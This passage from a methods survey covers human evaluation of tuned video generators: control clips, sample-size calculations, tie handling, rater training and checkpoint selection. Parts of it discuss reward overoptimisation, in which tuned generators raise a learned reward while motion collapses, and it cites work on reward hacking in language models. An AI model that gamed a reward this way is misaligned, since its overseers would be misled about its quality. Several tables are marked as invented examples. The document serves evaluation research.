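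Zhang and colleagues describe how they scaled the clips, and they released the code for their interface. *PhyMotion* reports that the clips were placed side by side at random and played in sync. Li and colleagues give one of the fuller accounts. They showed the editing instruction above two looping clips in random order and applied the five-second minimum, but their protocol doesn't state the player size or frame rate. They also promise to release the clips and the study's code.

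BT.500 calls for the fullest possible description of a test's configuration, materials, observers and methods, and P.910 has a chapter on information that a report must include. For a study of lost motion in generated video, another team would need at least the following playback settings:

- **Display:** side by side, one after the other, or a single clip, and how the study assigned sides or order.
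- **Start:** whether both clips loaded fully and began together.
- **Repetition:** the number of plays, whether they looped, and any gap between them.
- **Viewing time:** the minimum, when the timer started, and how long raters actually watched.
- **Controls:** whether raters could pause, scrub, replay or change the speed, and how often they did.
- **Frame rate:** the rate at which each model generated its clips, the rate on screen, and the conversion method.
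- **Duration:** the generated length, the length shown, and which part was cut.
- **Picture size:** the generated resolution, the size of the player, and any scaling or cropping.
- **Compression:** the format and the quality setting or data rate for each clip.
- **Sound and watermarks:** what the team removed or covered, and how.
- **Devices:** the permitted devices and the minimum window size.
- **Materials:** where to find the interface code and the exact video files that raters saw.

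## Control clips that test the raters

Suppose raters compare 200 pairs of clips from a base model and its tuned version, and they pick each model's clip about equally often as the one with more movement. The team reports no loss of motion. That is correct if tuning left the motion unchanged, but raters would give the same answers if every runner had slowed by a third and the video players were too small, or the raters too hurried, for anyone to notice.

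Control clips can show whether raters would notice lost motion. The team slows some of the base model's clips by a known amount, mixes them in with the others and counts how often raters notice. If raters usually notice a one-third slow-down but report none in the tuned model's clips, that is good evidence that the tuned model has lost less than a third of its speed. If they usually miss it, the study could not have detected a loss of that size. The control tests the question, the playback and the raters' effort together.

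### What each control can show

An attention check is a comparison with an obvious answer, such as a clip beside a black rectangle, and it catches people who click without watching. Someone who picks sides at random passes two such checks 25% of the time and four about 6% of the time. Passing shows only that a rater looked at the screen, and the rater may still confuse a run with a jog.

An identical pair shows the same file on both sides, so it measures how often raters report a difference that isn't there and whether they favour one side. If raters report more movement in one of two identical clips 30% of the time, a similar rate in the main comparison is not evidence of a real difference.

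An equivalent pair contains two clips that the same model made from the same prompt with different noise. These pairs are closer to the real task, because clips from a base model and its tuned version also differ in layout and timing. One clip may be better, but if the team labels the clips "first" and "second" at random, each label should win about half the time across all pairs. A clear departure from half suggests a mistake in the set-up, such as compressing one folder of files more heavily.

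For a repeated pair, the team shows the same two clips again later with the sides swapped. Suppose a rater really sees a difference in a share d of the pairs and guesses in the rest, with no lean to either side. Guesses match half the time, so the share of repeated pairs in which the rater picks the same clip twice is

d + (1 − d)/2

A rater who is consistent 80% of the time therefore sees a difference in about 60% of pairs. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a rater who always says the sharper clip has more movement would be perfectly consistent.

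Wu and colleagues checked GPT o3's labels by showing it each pair of clips in both orders. They kept its answer only if it chose the same clip both times and otherwise recorded a tie, which improved its accuracy on short segments by around 10%. They don't describe a similar check for their human labellers.

None of these controls shows whether raters notice lost motion. To test that, the team has to remove motion from some clips, and the result applies only to the kind of motion loss the team imitated.

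### A study with altered clips

Li and colleagues ran a human study of this kind on videos that software had edited according to written instructions. They recruited 25 people through Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants. They prepared 100 pairs from 30 source videos, and five people judged each pair, giving 500 votes.

In 90 of the pairs, an untouched edit appeared beside an altered version of itself:

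- Hold-2 keeps every second frame and shows it twice.
- Hold-4 keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times.
- The borrowed-motion version takes the first frame of the edit and bends it, frame by frame, to follow movement measured in a different video.

The other ten pairs each contained two genuine outputs of the editing software.

| Original edit compared with | Pairs | Votes for the original | 95% interval |
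|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-2 | 30 | 96% | 92 to 98 |
| Hold-4 | 30 | 98% | 94 to 99 |
| Borrowed motion | 30 | 100% | 97 to 100 |
| A second genuine output | 10 | 62% | 48 to 74 |

Li and colleagues then checked how often several automatic scores ranked the two clips in the same order as the human majority. These scores included the composite reward from their tuning experiments, a learned reward model called VideoScore, and VideoReward, the reward model by Liu and colleagues.

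| Automatic score | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Borrowed motion | All altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 23% | 13% | 60% | 32% |
| VideoScore | 33% | 44% | 59% | 46% |
| VideoReward, overall | 53% | 47% | 63% | 53% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 20% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| Li and colleagues' motion-aware reward | 90% | 93% | 77% | 87% |

(The motion-quality row is slightly inconsistent. Its three separate figures average 20%, and leaving out ties can't explain a total of 23%.)

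People almost always chose the original, so the motion-quality score's 23% agreement with the majority means that it was usually higher for the altered copy. A score insensitive to the change would have agreed with the majority about 50% of the time by chance.

The composite was nearly as bad, and tuning a video editor on it produced the 61% loss of motion described earlier. When Li and colleagues tuned the same editor on their motion-aware reward instead, motion on the same edits changed by only 1%. The motion-aware reward was trained on hold-2 and hold-4 copies but not on borrowed motion, so its 77% score on borrowed motion is the fairer test.

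The raters' judgements of altered copies differed from the composite's scores, and an automatic measure shows that tuning on the composite removed motion. Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the tuned editor's clips, however, so it is an open question whether viewers would have noticed that loss.

### Did raters reject lost movement or stutter?

Hold-2 and hold-4 copies show the whole action at its original speed, but at a half or a quarter of the frame rate. Raters may have disliked the resulting stutter, which a tuned model does not produce when it makes a jogger slow down smoothly. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that raters would notice the slower jogger.

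Li and colleagues made a smooth slow-down, but they report only how reward models scored it. They stretched the first fifth of each edit over the full length of the clip and created the missing frames by blending neighbouring ones. The composite scored the original higher than this slowed version in 34% of cases, and higher than the hold-2 version in 6%. For VideoScore, the figures were 74% and 58%. Stutter and slowness evidently affect these scores differently, and they may affect human ratings differently too.

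Raters would presumably notice a fivefold slow-down, but even their scores for these clips might reflect dislike of the double outlines that blending creates rather than the slower motion.

The borrowed-motion clips were easier still to judge, because a face that bends along the path of someone else's arm looks wrong even to a viewer who doesn't care how much things move. The unanimous result still shows that raters won't accept just any movement, which is useful to know before the panel judges jittery clips.

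The wording of the question also limits what we can conclude from the study. Raters answered "Which video better executes the instruction" on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". If the instruction was to turn a jacket red, the jacket is just as red in the stuttering copy. Raters rejected that copy anyway, so they were probably judging overall quality. Their votes therefore don't show how they would answer a question about the amount of movement, or how raters would judge clips generated from text alone.

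The study's other controls were weak because almost anyone who was watching would pass them. One attention check paired a genuine clip with a frozen black screen, and the other paired it with heavy noise. All 25 raters passed both.

The 62% result for pairs of genuine outputs is compatible with an even split, so it is not evidence of a faulty set-up. But it comes from only ten pairs, and five people who watch the same pair may prefer one clip for the same reason, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval.

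That interval fits 31 votes out of 50. Li and colleagues say they dropped "about the same" answers before counting, so apparently nobody gave that answer for any of the ten pairs. Perhaps every pair had a visible difference. The paper doesn't report the number of such answers, which would have shown how readily these raters name a winner.

### Frozen copies

Freezing a clip completely is the easiest alteration to make, but a test that uses only frozen clips can overstate how well raters detect lost motion. Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a multimodal model, to score edits from 1 to 7. The originals averaged 5.29, the hold-2 copies 5.38, the hold-4 copies 5.29 and the frozen copies 3.71. A team that tested the model only on frozen clips would have concluded that it was sensitive to motion. Human raters who pass a test with frozen clips could likewise miss every milder loss.

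In the frozen-copy test described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher about 70% of the time and VideoReward about 20%. They suspect the difference comes from how each model combines its scores. VideoReward takes a plain average of its aspect scores, while VisionReward's weights come from people's overall choices and could reflect a human preference for stiller clips.

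Wu and colleagues report no human version of this test, and Li and colleagues include no frozen edits among their scored pairs. A human version would be cheap to run, but its results would need careful interpretation. A frozen copy keeps the faults of one frame but loses all the flicker, morphing and identity change, so it is cleaner than the original. Raters who choose the frozen copy of a badly flickering clip may only be avoiding the flicker. If they also chose frozen copies of clean clips when the prompt asked for movement, such as a cartwheel, that would show a real preference for stillness.

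### How this fits with motion bias

Li and colleagues' raters nearly always rejected the copies with suppressed motion, whereas Wu and colleagues argue that labellers often choose the clip that moves less. Both can be right because the pairs were different. An altered copy keeps its original's subject, layout and visual faults, such as bent fingers. Two independently generated clips differ in their faults as well as their motion, and the clip with more motion tends to have more faults.

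In the choice model introduced earlier, the advantage in faults (F) is close to zero when both clips in a pair come from the same source clip, unless the alteration adds a fault.

Holding frames adds a fault, which is stutter. As an invented example, suppose raters give faults a weight of 0.8 and motion a weight of zero, and stutter counts as a fault of size 4. The original then wins σ(3.2) ≈ 96% of the time, the same rate as in the study. The study's result therefore doesn't show whether raters value movement or are indifferent to it.

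Pairing clips with smoothly slowed copies could help distinguish these raters. One group would say which clip moves more, and another which is better. If the first group nearly always picked the normal-speed clip while the second split evenly, people could see the lost motion but didn't mind it. If both groups favoured the normal-speed clip, people would value the movement, and a preference for stiller clips in ordinary pairs would probably come from faults in the clips that move more.

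Researchers could also measure the trade-off between movement and flicker by adding flicker to the normal-speed clip in small steps until half the raters switch to a clean copy at half speed. A panel that switches at the first trace of flicker is likely to favour stiller clips in ordinary pairs, while one that tolerates strong flicker to keep the movement is not.

### Altered videos made for other purposes

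Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) built a set of distorted videos that would suit such a test. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, they studied Fréchet video distance (FVD), an automatic measure of how far a collection of generated videos lies from a collection of real ones. At each of five strengths, they warped or blurred real videos in two ways. One version has the same distortion in every frame, and the other has an equally strong distortion that changes at random from frame to frame, so the picture flickers.

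A measure for still images gave the steady and flickering versions scores within about 1% of each other, so their frames were about equally damaged. FVD often changed little too. On a set of talking faces, flickering blur raised it by only 3.6% over steady blur, although flickering warps raised it by 51%. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes this weakness to the video network that FVD normally uses, whose features respond more to appearance than to flicker.

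Ge and colleagues say that most people would pick the steadier version as closer to the real videos. They are probably right, but they report no rater study and so no human detection rates for these distortions. A human study could use their method of constructing pairs of clips that match frame by frame and differ only over time.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made something closer to a slow-motion control in *Diffusion-APO*. To train a ranking model that wouldn't favour near-static videos, they dropped and interpolated frames in ordinary clips to create slow-motion versions with the same single-frame quality. This gave them about 7,000 training pairs showing people and 3,000 showing other subjects.

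The paper reports that the finished ranking model agrees well with human preferences, but it doesn't give separate results for the slow-motion pairs or describe testing whether people notice the slowing. The model's instructions also rank clips by visual distortion first, and by motion only when distortion is similar. A slow clip with better hands would still beat a fast one, and that preference creates the motion bias.

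### How much slowing do people notice?

De’Sperati and Baud Bovy (2017), in *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match*, showed 100 people footage of a match at altered speeds under conditions that resembled watching television. Nobody spontaneously noticed changes of up to 12%, even when asked to report anything odd about the motion. The just noticeable difference, roughly the smallest change that viewers can reliably detect, was 18%, but it fell to 9% in a more controlled speed-discrimination task.

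A generated clip of one jogger may be easier or harder to judge than a football match. *Time and video speed perception* says there is surprisingly little research on how people perceive altered video speed, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that a tuned model could slow every runner by 10% without anyone mentioning it.

Viewers also have a slight tendency to underestimate speed. *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips* concludes that the best playback speed may not be the speed a scene was filmed at. When asked whether movement is too slow, about right or too fast, some raters may call an unaltered clip too slow. Their answers to unaltered clips give the baseline, and a copy sped up to 1.25 times the original speed would show whether they prefer a faster pace.

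Testing raters with clips at many speeds has a precedent in medicine. *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception* (2019) varied the playback speed of surgical training videos from 0.4 to 3.6 times normal, in steps of 0.4. Crowd workers were asked whether a clip ran in real time or had been edited to change its speed. For slowed clips, the question mentioned only slowing, which hints at the answer. The researchers changed the speed by removing or adding frames, which can cause stutter. A control set for generated video needs a more neutral question and a smoother way to change speed.

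### A graded set of slow-downs

The following set of control clips is a proposal, not a published protocol. It contains unaltered clips and clips smoothly slowed by factors of 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 4. The mildest slow-down reduces speed by 20%, which is near the limit that de’Sperati and Baud Bovy found for casual viewing. Almost everyone should notice the fourfold slow-down.

Most of the source clips should come from the base model, because raters will be judging generated video. The clips should show continuous actions with plenty of visible movement, such as jogging or cycling. A five-second copy at half speed contains only the first 2.5 seconds of the original action. This doesn't matter for jogging, but it would cut off a cartwheel, and raters might then react to the missing landing instead of the speed.

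Slowing a finished clip requires interpolating new frames, which can change more than the speed, so the normal-speed version should go through the same software. If the team generates that version's frames at times between the original ones, it will also contain interpolated frames, and raters can't use interpolation faults to spot the slowed copy.

A few clips of real people, filmed at 240 frames a second, avoid the problem. Playing every tenth frame at 24 frames a second gives normal speed. Playing every eighth slows the motion by a factor of 1.25, and every fifth by a factor of 2. For factors of 1.5 and 4, the software can pick the nearest frame, which is never more than about 2 milliseconds off. If raters do much better on these clips than on the generated ones, interpolation or the generator's own faults may be obscuring the difference in speed.

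The most important choice is which clip to show beside the slowed one. If raters see the slowed clip beside its own original, the two joggers start in the same place and visibly drift apart. The main comparison is harder because clips from a base model and its tuned version don't line up this way. Most control pairs should therefore combine a normal-speed clip with a slowed clip that the base model made from the same prompt with different noise. Pairs made from one clip are still useful for the questions about motion bias above.

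Control pairs must be presented like all the others, with the same prompt display, player settings and questions. No rater should see the same source clip at two speeds. It also helps to show the fourfold slow-downs late in the session, because an early one could alert raters to slow motion and make the panel seem better at detecting it than it was.

Slowing a clip down imitates only one way of losing motion. A tuned model might also make movements smaller, so that a dancer keeps her tempo but raises her arms to her shoulders instead of over her head. Pairs of gentle and intense prompts, like those in *HumanScore*, could supply controls for smaller movements. Li and colleagues' alteration, which holds the middle 40% of a clip still, is a suitable control for temporary freezing, although again they report only how reward models scored it.

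### Reading off a detection threshold

Suppose raters see 100 pairs at each level, with one judgement per pair, and answer "In which clip does the main subject move more?" The numbers in this table are invented. In the first row, both clips are unaltered, and the team has labelled one "slowed" at random.

| Slow-down | Speed left | Picked the normal-speed clip | Picked the slowed clip | No visible difference | Detection score |
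|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 100% | 24% | 24% | 52% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 40% | 18% | 42% | 22 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 57% | 12% | 31% | 45 |
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 6% | 16% | 72 |
| 4 | 25% | 95% | 1% | 4% | 94 |

The detection score is the percentage of raters who picked the normal-speed clip minus the percentage who picked the slowed one. Guesses and chance differences between the clips should favour each clip equally often, so the subtraction cancels them on average. Without the subtraction, the 24% in the first row would look like detection even though there was nothing to detect.

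To plot the result, put the slow-down on the horizontal axis and the detection score on the vertical axis. Equal ratios should take up equal space, so that the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 2 to 4. Then join the points, draw a horizontal line at a score of 50 and read off where the two lines cross. Here that happens between 1.5 and 2:

(50 − 45) / (72 − 45) ≈ 0.19 of the way, or a slow-down of about 1.6

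The threshold is therefore about 63% of normal speed. 50 is a conventional choice, and the team could use another value if they fixed it before the study. If they tested more speeds, they could fit a smooth S-shaped curve instead of joining the points.

Now suppose that in the main comparison raters see more movement in the base model's clip in 27% of pairs, more in the tuned model's in 24%, and no difference in the rest. The score is 3. The control table gives an idea of what different losses would have produced:

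| Assumed effect of tuning | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Every clip slows by 1.5 | 45 |
| 30% of clips slow by 2, the rest are unchanged | 0.30 × 72 ≈ 22 |
| 10% of clips slow by 2, the rest are unchanged | 0.10 × 72 ≈ 7 |

A score of 3 is good evidence against the first two losses if the study is reasonably large. It can't exclude the third, because a few points could easily be chance. The team can report no sign of a general slow-down of 1.5 or more, which is much more useful than reporting "no loss of motion".

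A second team might get the same score of 3 with small video players and hurried raters. If its raters scored only 5 on control clips slowed by a factor of 1.5, every runner in the tuned model's clips could have lost a third of their speed without the study detecting it.

Excluding raters who miss the slowed clips would be a mistake when measuring overall preference, which is supposed to represent the people who will watch the videos. Failing an obvious attention check is a fair reason to exclude someone, but missing a slow-down of 1.25 is normal. Excluding those raters would lower the threshold and leave a panel that notices more than ordinary viewers do. That could help when raters are asked only which clip moves more.

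## How many prompts, raters and checkpoints a study needs

A study with demanding prompts, a direct question about motion and attentive raters can still miss a loss of motion if it collects too few votes. It can also test the wrong checkpoint, because motion may remain stable for much of a tuning run and then collapse.

### Votes needed for a win rate

Suppose a tuned model's true win rate is 55%. A team wants an 80% chance of telling this from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. It needs

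n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.55 − 0.50)² = 784 independent votes

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when raters split evenly. Halving the difference quadruples the number of votes:

| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
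| 65% | 87 |

Each result a team reports needs its own votes. If the team also wants to detect a 55% win rate on motion-demanding prompts alone, it needs another 784 votes on those prompts.

Many of the papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed used fewer than 100 samples per model. With 100 independent votes, a study has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 64% or more. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), which describes a generator tuned with DPO, introduces a benchmark of 128 prompts. With one vote per prompt, the win rate needed for 80% power would be about 62%.

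### More raters or more prompts?

Raters who watch the same pair see the same melted hand, so their votes tend to agree. Five votes on one pair therefore carry less information than five votes on five pairs. If m people rate each pair and ρ is the correlation between their votes, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With five raters and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The team then needs about 1,725 votes on 345 pairs instead of one vote on each of 784 pairs. The table shows the trade-off for detecting a 55% win rate at the same correlation.

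| Raters per pair | Factor | Pairs | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 784 | 784 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 418 | 1,254 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 345 | 1,725 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 290 | 2,900 |

The team would need about 235 pairs even with unlimited raters. New prompts require only computing time, so using one rater per pair is usually the most efficient way to estimate a win rate. A subset of pairs still needs several raters so that the team can measure how well they agree.

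Suppose a DPO-tuned generator wins 55% of the votes in a study with 300 prompts and three raters per prompt. The strength of this evidence depends on how correlated the three votes on each prompt are.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent votes | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 51.7% to 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 562 | 50.9% to 59.1% |
| 0.7 | 375 | 50.0% to 60.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 49.4% to 60.6% |

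At 0.3, the improvement is probably real but may be tiny. A study of this size would also miss a true win rate of 55% about a third of the time.

Votes can also be linked by a shared prompt, because pairs made from one prompt resemble each other, or by a shared rater, who brings the same habits to every pair. If two people split the rating equally and one always picks the sharper clip, half the votes reflect that habit. Zhang and colleagues used 76 crowd workers and limited each to 250 tasks.

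Researchers can use a bootstrap to account for the link between votes on the same prompt. They draw prompts at random with replacement, keep every vote on each prompt drawn, and recalculate the win rate. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled individual annotations instead, although each of their prompts supplied ten pairs, so their intervals may be too narrow.

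### Three ways to count a tie

Suppose raters compare 400 pairs, and the tuned model wins 120, loses 80 and ties 200. The team can drop the ties, count each as half a win, or model them as a third outcome.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Counted as half a win | (120 + 100) / 400 | 55% |
| Modelled | See below | 56.7% |

The modelled figure comes from the Rao–Kupper model, which Zhang and colleagues use. It gives each model a strength, here a for the tuned model and b for the base model:

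P(tuned wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(base wins) = b / (b + θa)

The remaining probability goes to ties. θ describes how readily raters call a tie, and at θ = 1 they never do. Fitting the counts above gives a strength ratio of 1.31 and a θ of 3.05. Under this fit, the tuned model would win 1.31 / 2.31 ≈ 56.7% of pairs if raters had to choose a winner every time.

The way a study treats ties changes the reported win rate much more than the strength of the evidence. If a model wins 60% of 200 decided pairs and another 200 pairs are ties, its win rate is 60% with ties dropped and 55% with each tie counted as half. Both figures lie about 2.8 standard errors above an even split. Comparing studies that count ties differently can therefore mislead. If two thirds of pairs are ties, as in the whole-clip labels that Wu and colleagues collected, a 60% win rate among decided pairs becomes 53% when each tie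 counts as half. At that tie rate, a team that drops ties would need about 2,350 pairs to get 784 decided ones. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately lets readers calculate either win rate.

Ties also matter when developers train a reward model. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained without them often gave clearly different scores to two clips that people considered equal. They then trained a version that models ties, with θ fixed at 5, which implies that two equally good clips tie two thirds of the time. This version gave tied clips much closer scores. If a reward model doesn't account for ties, a generator might earn reward during tuning for changes that nobody sees.

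### What a single rating hides

The Bradley–Terry model is the Rao–Kupper model without ties. It gives each generator one strength, and a generator's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. Elo ratings express the same idea on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Unlike Elo, a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't give later votes more weight.

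Such ratings help when a study includes many models. A model's plain win rate is lower if it happened to face strong opponents, and the fitted strengths correct for this. With only a base model and a tuned model, the rating gives the same information as the win rate on a different scale.

A single overall rating can't show that a model improved on one axis and got worse on another. Liu and colleagues report that a version of DPO improved visual quality and motion quality at the expense of text alignment. Their reward model preferred the tuned clips to the base model's in 88% of cases on visual quality and 91% on motion quality, but in only 28% on text alignment. Pooling the three results equally gives a win rate of 69%, or a lead of about 140 Elo points. On text alignment alone, the tuned model would trail by about 160. These preferences came from a reward model, but pooling human votes would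 hide the trade-off in the same way.

### Training raters

In the T2VHE protocol by Zhang and colleagues, raters compare two clips on six points: video quality, temporal quality, motion quality, text alignment, ethical robustness and personal preference. Raters learn each point from written guidance that lists two or three things to look for and gives an example and a worked analysis of each.

To test this training, the team compared Mechanical Turk workers with raters recruited by the laboratory. All the Turk workers had the platform's "Master" status and received the training. Some laboratory raters also received the training, while the others saw only the question definitions. The table gives Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

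| Question | Untrained lab raters with each other | Trained lab raters with each other | Untrained lab raters with Turk workers | Trained lab raters with Turk workers | Turk workers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Temporal quality | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Motion quality | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.088 | 0.338 | 0.249 |
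| Text alignment | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Ethical robustness | 0.055 | 0.107 | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Personal preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.297 |

Training improved agreement most clearly on motion. Untrained raters barely agreed with the Turk workers about motion, presumably because "motion quality" can mean many things. After training, the two groups also ranked the five generators in the same order.

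As with JUICE, higher agreement doesn't show that raters notice lost motion. T2VHE's motion question covers fluidity, physical plausibility and whether there is enough movement, so raters can agree that a slow, graceful clip is better. The trained raters also all learned the same definitions, including any bias in them. Six of the paper's authors helped annotate, and the paper warns that laboratory raters tend to favour new models.

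For two-way votes, α is close to the correlation between raters of the same pair, so these figures make 0.3 a reasonable starting point for planning a study. But the five generators differed a lot, and raters might agree less when comparing a base model with its tuned version. A pilot with a few dozen pairs can give a better estimate.

Careless votes pull the win rate towards 50%, so a study with careless raters needs more votes. If raters give the wrong answer in 20% of votes, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 56%, and the team needs 544 votes instead of 196. If 40% of votes are wrong, the same win rate shows up as 52%, and the team needs 4,900.

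Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in training data. Randomly reversing 40% of the labels hurt the tuned generator more than discarding half of them. The generator's visual quality score, as measured by VisionReward, fell from 0.376 to 0.250 with the reversed labels and to 0.305 with half the labels discarded.

Recent human studies guard against such errors in very different ways. Liu and colleagues had two people judge each sample and a third settle disagreements. This gives one dependable verdict per sample, so the margin of error should depend on the number of samples, not the number of votes. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on image generators, used the first 30 prompts of its test set and a single rater, who was one of its authors. A study with 30 votes can reliably detect only a win rate of about 75% or higher, and a study with one rater cannot measure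 agreement between raters.

### Rating only some of the pairs

Comparing five generators in every combination takes ten pairs per prompt. For their 200 prompts, Zhang and colleagues therefore had 2,000 pairs. They reduced the work in four steps:

1. Software calculates seven VBench scores for every clip, including dynamic degree, and adds them up after normalising them.
2. Raters begin with 200 pairs from prompts whose clips have similar totals, because automatic scores separate these least well.
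3. The remaining pairs arrive in batches of 80. The software skips some of them at random, mostly pairs from generators that already look far apart.
4. Rating stops when the order of the generators has stayed the same through five consecutive updates.

Each rater judged 1,068 pairs on average, 47% fewer than the full set, and the final ranking was the same. About three quarters of the skipped pairs involved Gen-2, which was clearly the strongest generator.

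Most of this saving disappears when a study compares only a base model and a tuned model, because there are no lopsided match-ups to skip. Sorting clips by automatic scores also makes the rated pairs a non-random sample, so their win rate may not hold for the full set. With two models, a stable order is weak evidence that one is better, since one will usually be slightly ahead even if they are equally good.

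A team that tests at the 5% level after each fifth of its planned votes, and stops at the first significant result, raises its chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Fixing the number of prompts in advance is safer.

### Comparing several checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during tuning. Most studies compare the base model with one final checkpoint, which can't show when a fault appeared or whether an earlier version was better. If raters like the two equally, tuning may have changed nothing, or improved the clips for 500 steps and then made them worse over the next 500.

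*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracked a small generator while tuning it on a fixed reward model that scores the compressed, still noisy video. All scores in this table are automatic.

| Step | Reward | VBench dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

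The reward and the consistency score kept rising while measured motion fell by more than half. Imaging quality had hardly changed by step 500, so a team tracking only that score might have continued training. The dynamic degree scores all match whole numbers of clips out of 72. If the sample was 72 clips, the drop by step 500 could still be due to chance, but the drop by step 1,000 is too large for that.

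Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator moving away from the kinds of video the reward model was trained to judge. The gap between the reward model's scores for generated and real clips widened from 0.115 to 0.241 during the run. This gap is an easy warning sign to check, because a reward model that scores generated clips further and further above real ones has probably stopped measuring quality.

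Motion doesn't always decline steadily. In another of their runs, the reward model was still being trained during tuning, but the training objective lacked a term that keeps generated clips close to real ones. Dynamic degree was 68.06 for the base model, 83.72 at step 350, 70.83 at step 400 and 16.67 at step 450. Comparing only the base model with step 400 would have suggested that tuning had not reduced motion, and would have missed the drop by step 450.

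*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) also tracked its generators over long tuning runs, using the overall score from VBench-2.0, a newer edition of the benchmark. With PickScore as the reward, the overall score soon fell far below the base model's. With the reward model by Liu and colleagues, it rose at first and then gradually declined, so a single late comparison would have missed the earlier improvement.

The practice of plotting quality against the amount of optimisation comes from work on language models. Su and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues (2023) with establishing how reward overoptimisation grows in those models. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model in place of human judges. The video curves above also rest on automatic scores, so they show when a benchmark score changed, which may be before or after viewers would notice a difference.

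In a human version, the team could save many checkpoints and pick about five, spaced by how much the reward has risen. Spacing them by training steps is risky because the pace of change varies so much. In one run by Su and colleagues without a safeguard based on real videos, blurring began around step 15 and the clips collapsed by step 100. The team would then generate clips from every checkpoint using the same prompts and starting noise, and have raters compare each checkpoint's clips with the base model's.

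The next table shows invented results for 400 pairs per checkpoint, with one vote per pair on each question. The motion score is the percentage of votes for the tuned model's clip as the one with more movement, minus the percentage for the base model's clip.

| Step | Reward | Overall win rate against base | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.58 | 57% | −2 |
| 400 | 0.65 | 62% | −11 |
| 600 | 0.71 | 63% | −24 |
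| 800 | 0.76 | 58% | −38 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 50% | −52 |

The reward rises throughout training. Overall preference stops rising with it after step 600, but the loss of motion already exceeds the margin of error of about 7 points at step 400. Testing only the final model would have shown an even split and missed the better earlier checkpoints. If the study had tested every checkpoint but asked only for overall preference, it would have recommended step 400 or 600 without detecting the loss of motion.

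The loss of motion at step 200 is too small to distinguish from chance, so that checkpoint is a sensible candidate if motion matters. To choose between steps 400 and 600, raters should compare the two directly, because their win rates against the base model are too close to settle the choice.

The whole study takes 4,000 votes. A team with less money could begin with 100 pairs per checkpoint and use the rest of its votes on checkpoints near the point where motion starts to fall. Raters should also compare pairs in which both clips come from the base model, as described for control clips, to show what results to expect when the true score is zero.

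### Stopping early

Liu and colleagues report that excessive training with DPO made a video generator's quality much worse, even as particular aspects improved. They also warn that people may see a marked drop in quality while the reward model's scores stay high. To limit the damage, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Wu and colleagues had similar trouble when they tuned all the weights, so they relied on LoRA and early stopping. *DOLLAR* also suggests early stopping or choosing among checkpoints. It advises against simply slowing the training, because that takes much longer and doesn't remove the cause.

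Early stopping protects motion only if the stopping criterion measures motion. In the run shown in the first *CoRe* table, developers who waited for a clear drop in imaging quality would have stopped training too late to protect motion.

### Choosing the checkpoint and the clips

The reward used for tuning is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint. In that *CoRe* table, choosing by that reward would select step 1,000, which had the least motion. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* takes a better approach by testing with automatic judges that are separate from the training reward. For video, at least one of those judges has to measure movement, since two still-image rewards can both miss a loss of motion.

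Even with a good measure, a team can overstate a checkpoint's win rate if it uses the same results to choose the checkpoint and to report on it. Suppose five checkpoints are exactly as good as the base model, and each is compared with it in 100 independent votes. By chance, the highest of the five win rates will average about 56%, although the true rate is 50%. The team should choose the checkpoint with one set of prompts and measure its win rate with another.

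The choice of checkpoint can also depend heavily on the measure. *VideoScore2* (2025), which trained a model to rate videos, compared six checkpoints by how well they reproduced human scores. Exact matches were most common at step 600, matches within one point were most common at step 300, and correlation was highest at step 200. Its developers considered all three measures and chose step 300. That is defensible, but a team that already preferred one of these three checkpoints could have justified it by picking the measure that favoured it.

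If one tuning method overoptimises sooner than another, testing both after equal training compares a model that has already degraded with one that has not. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which tuned language models, reports the competing method's benchmark score at its peak and at the end of training. The paper's method beat both scores, which is much stronger evidence than beating only the final one.

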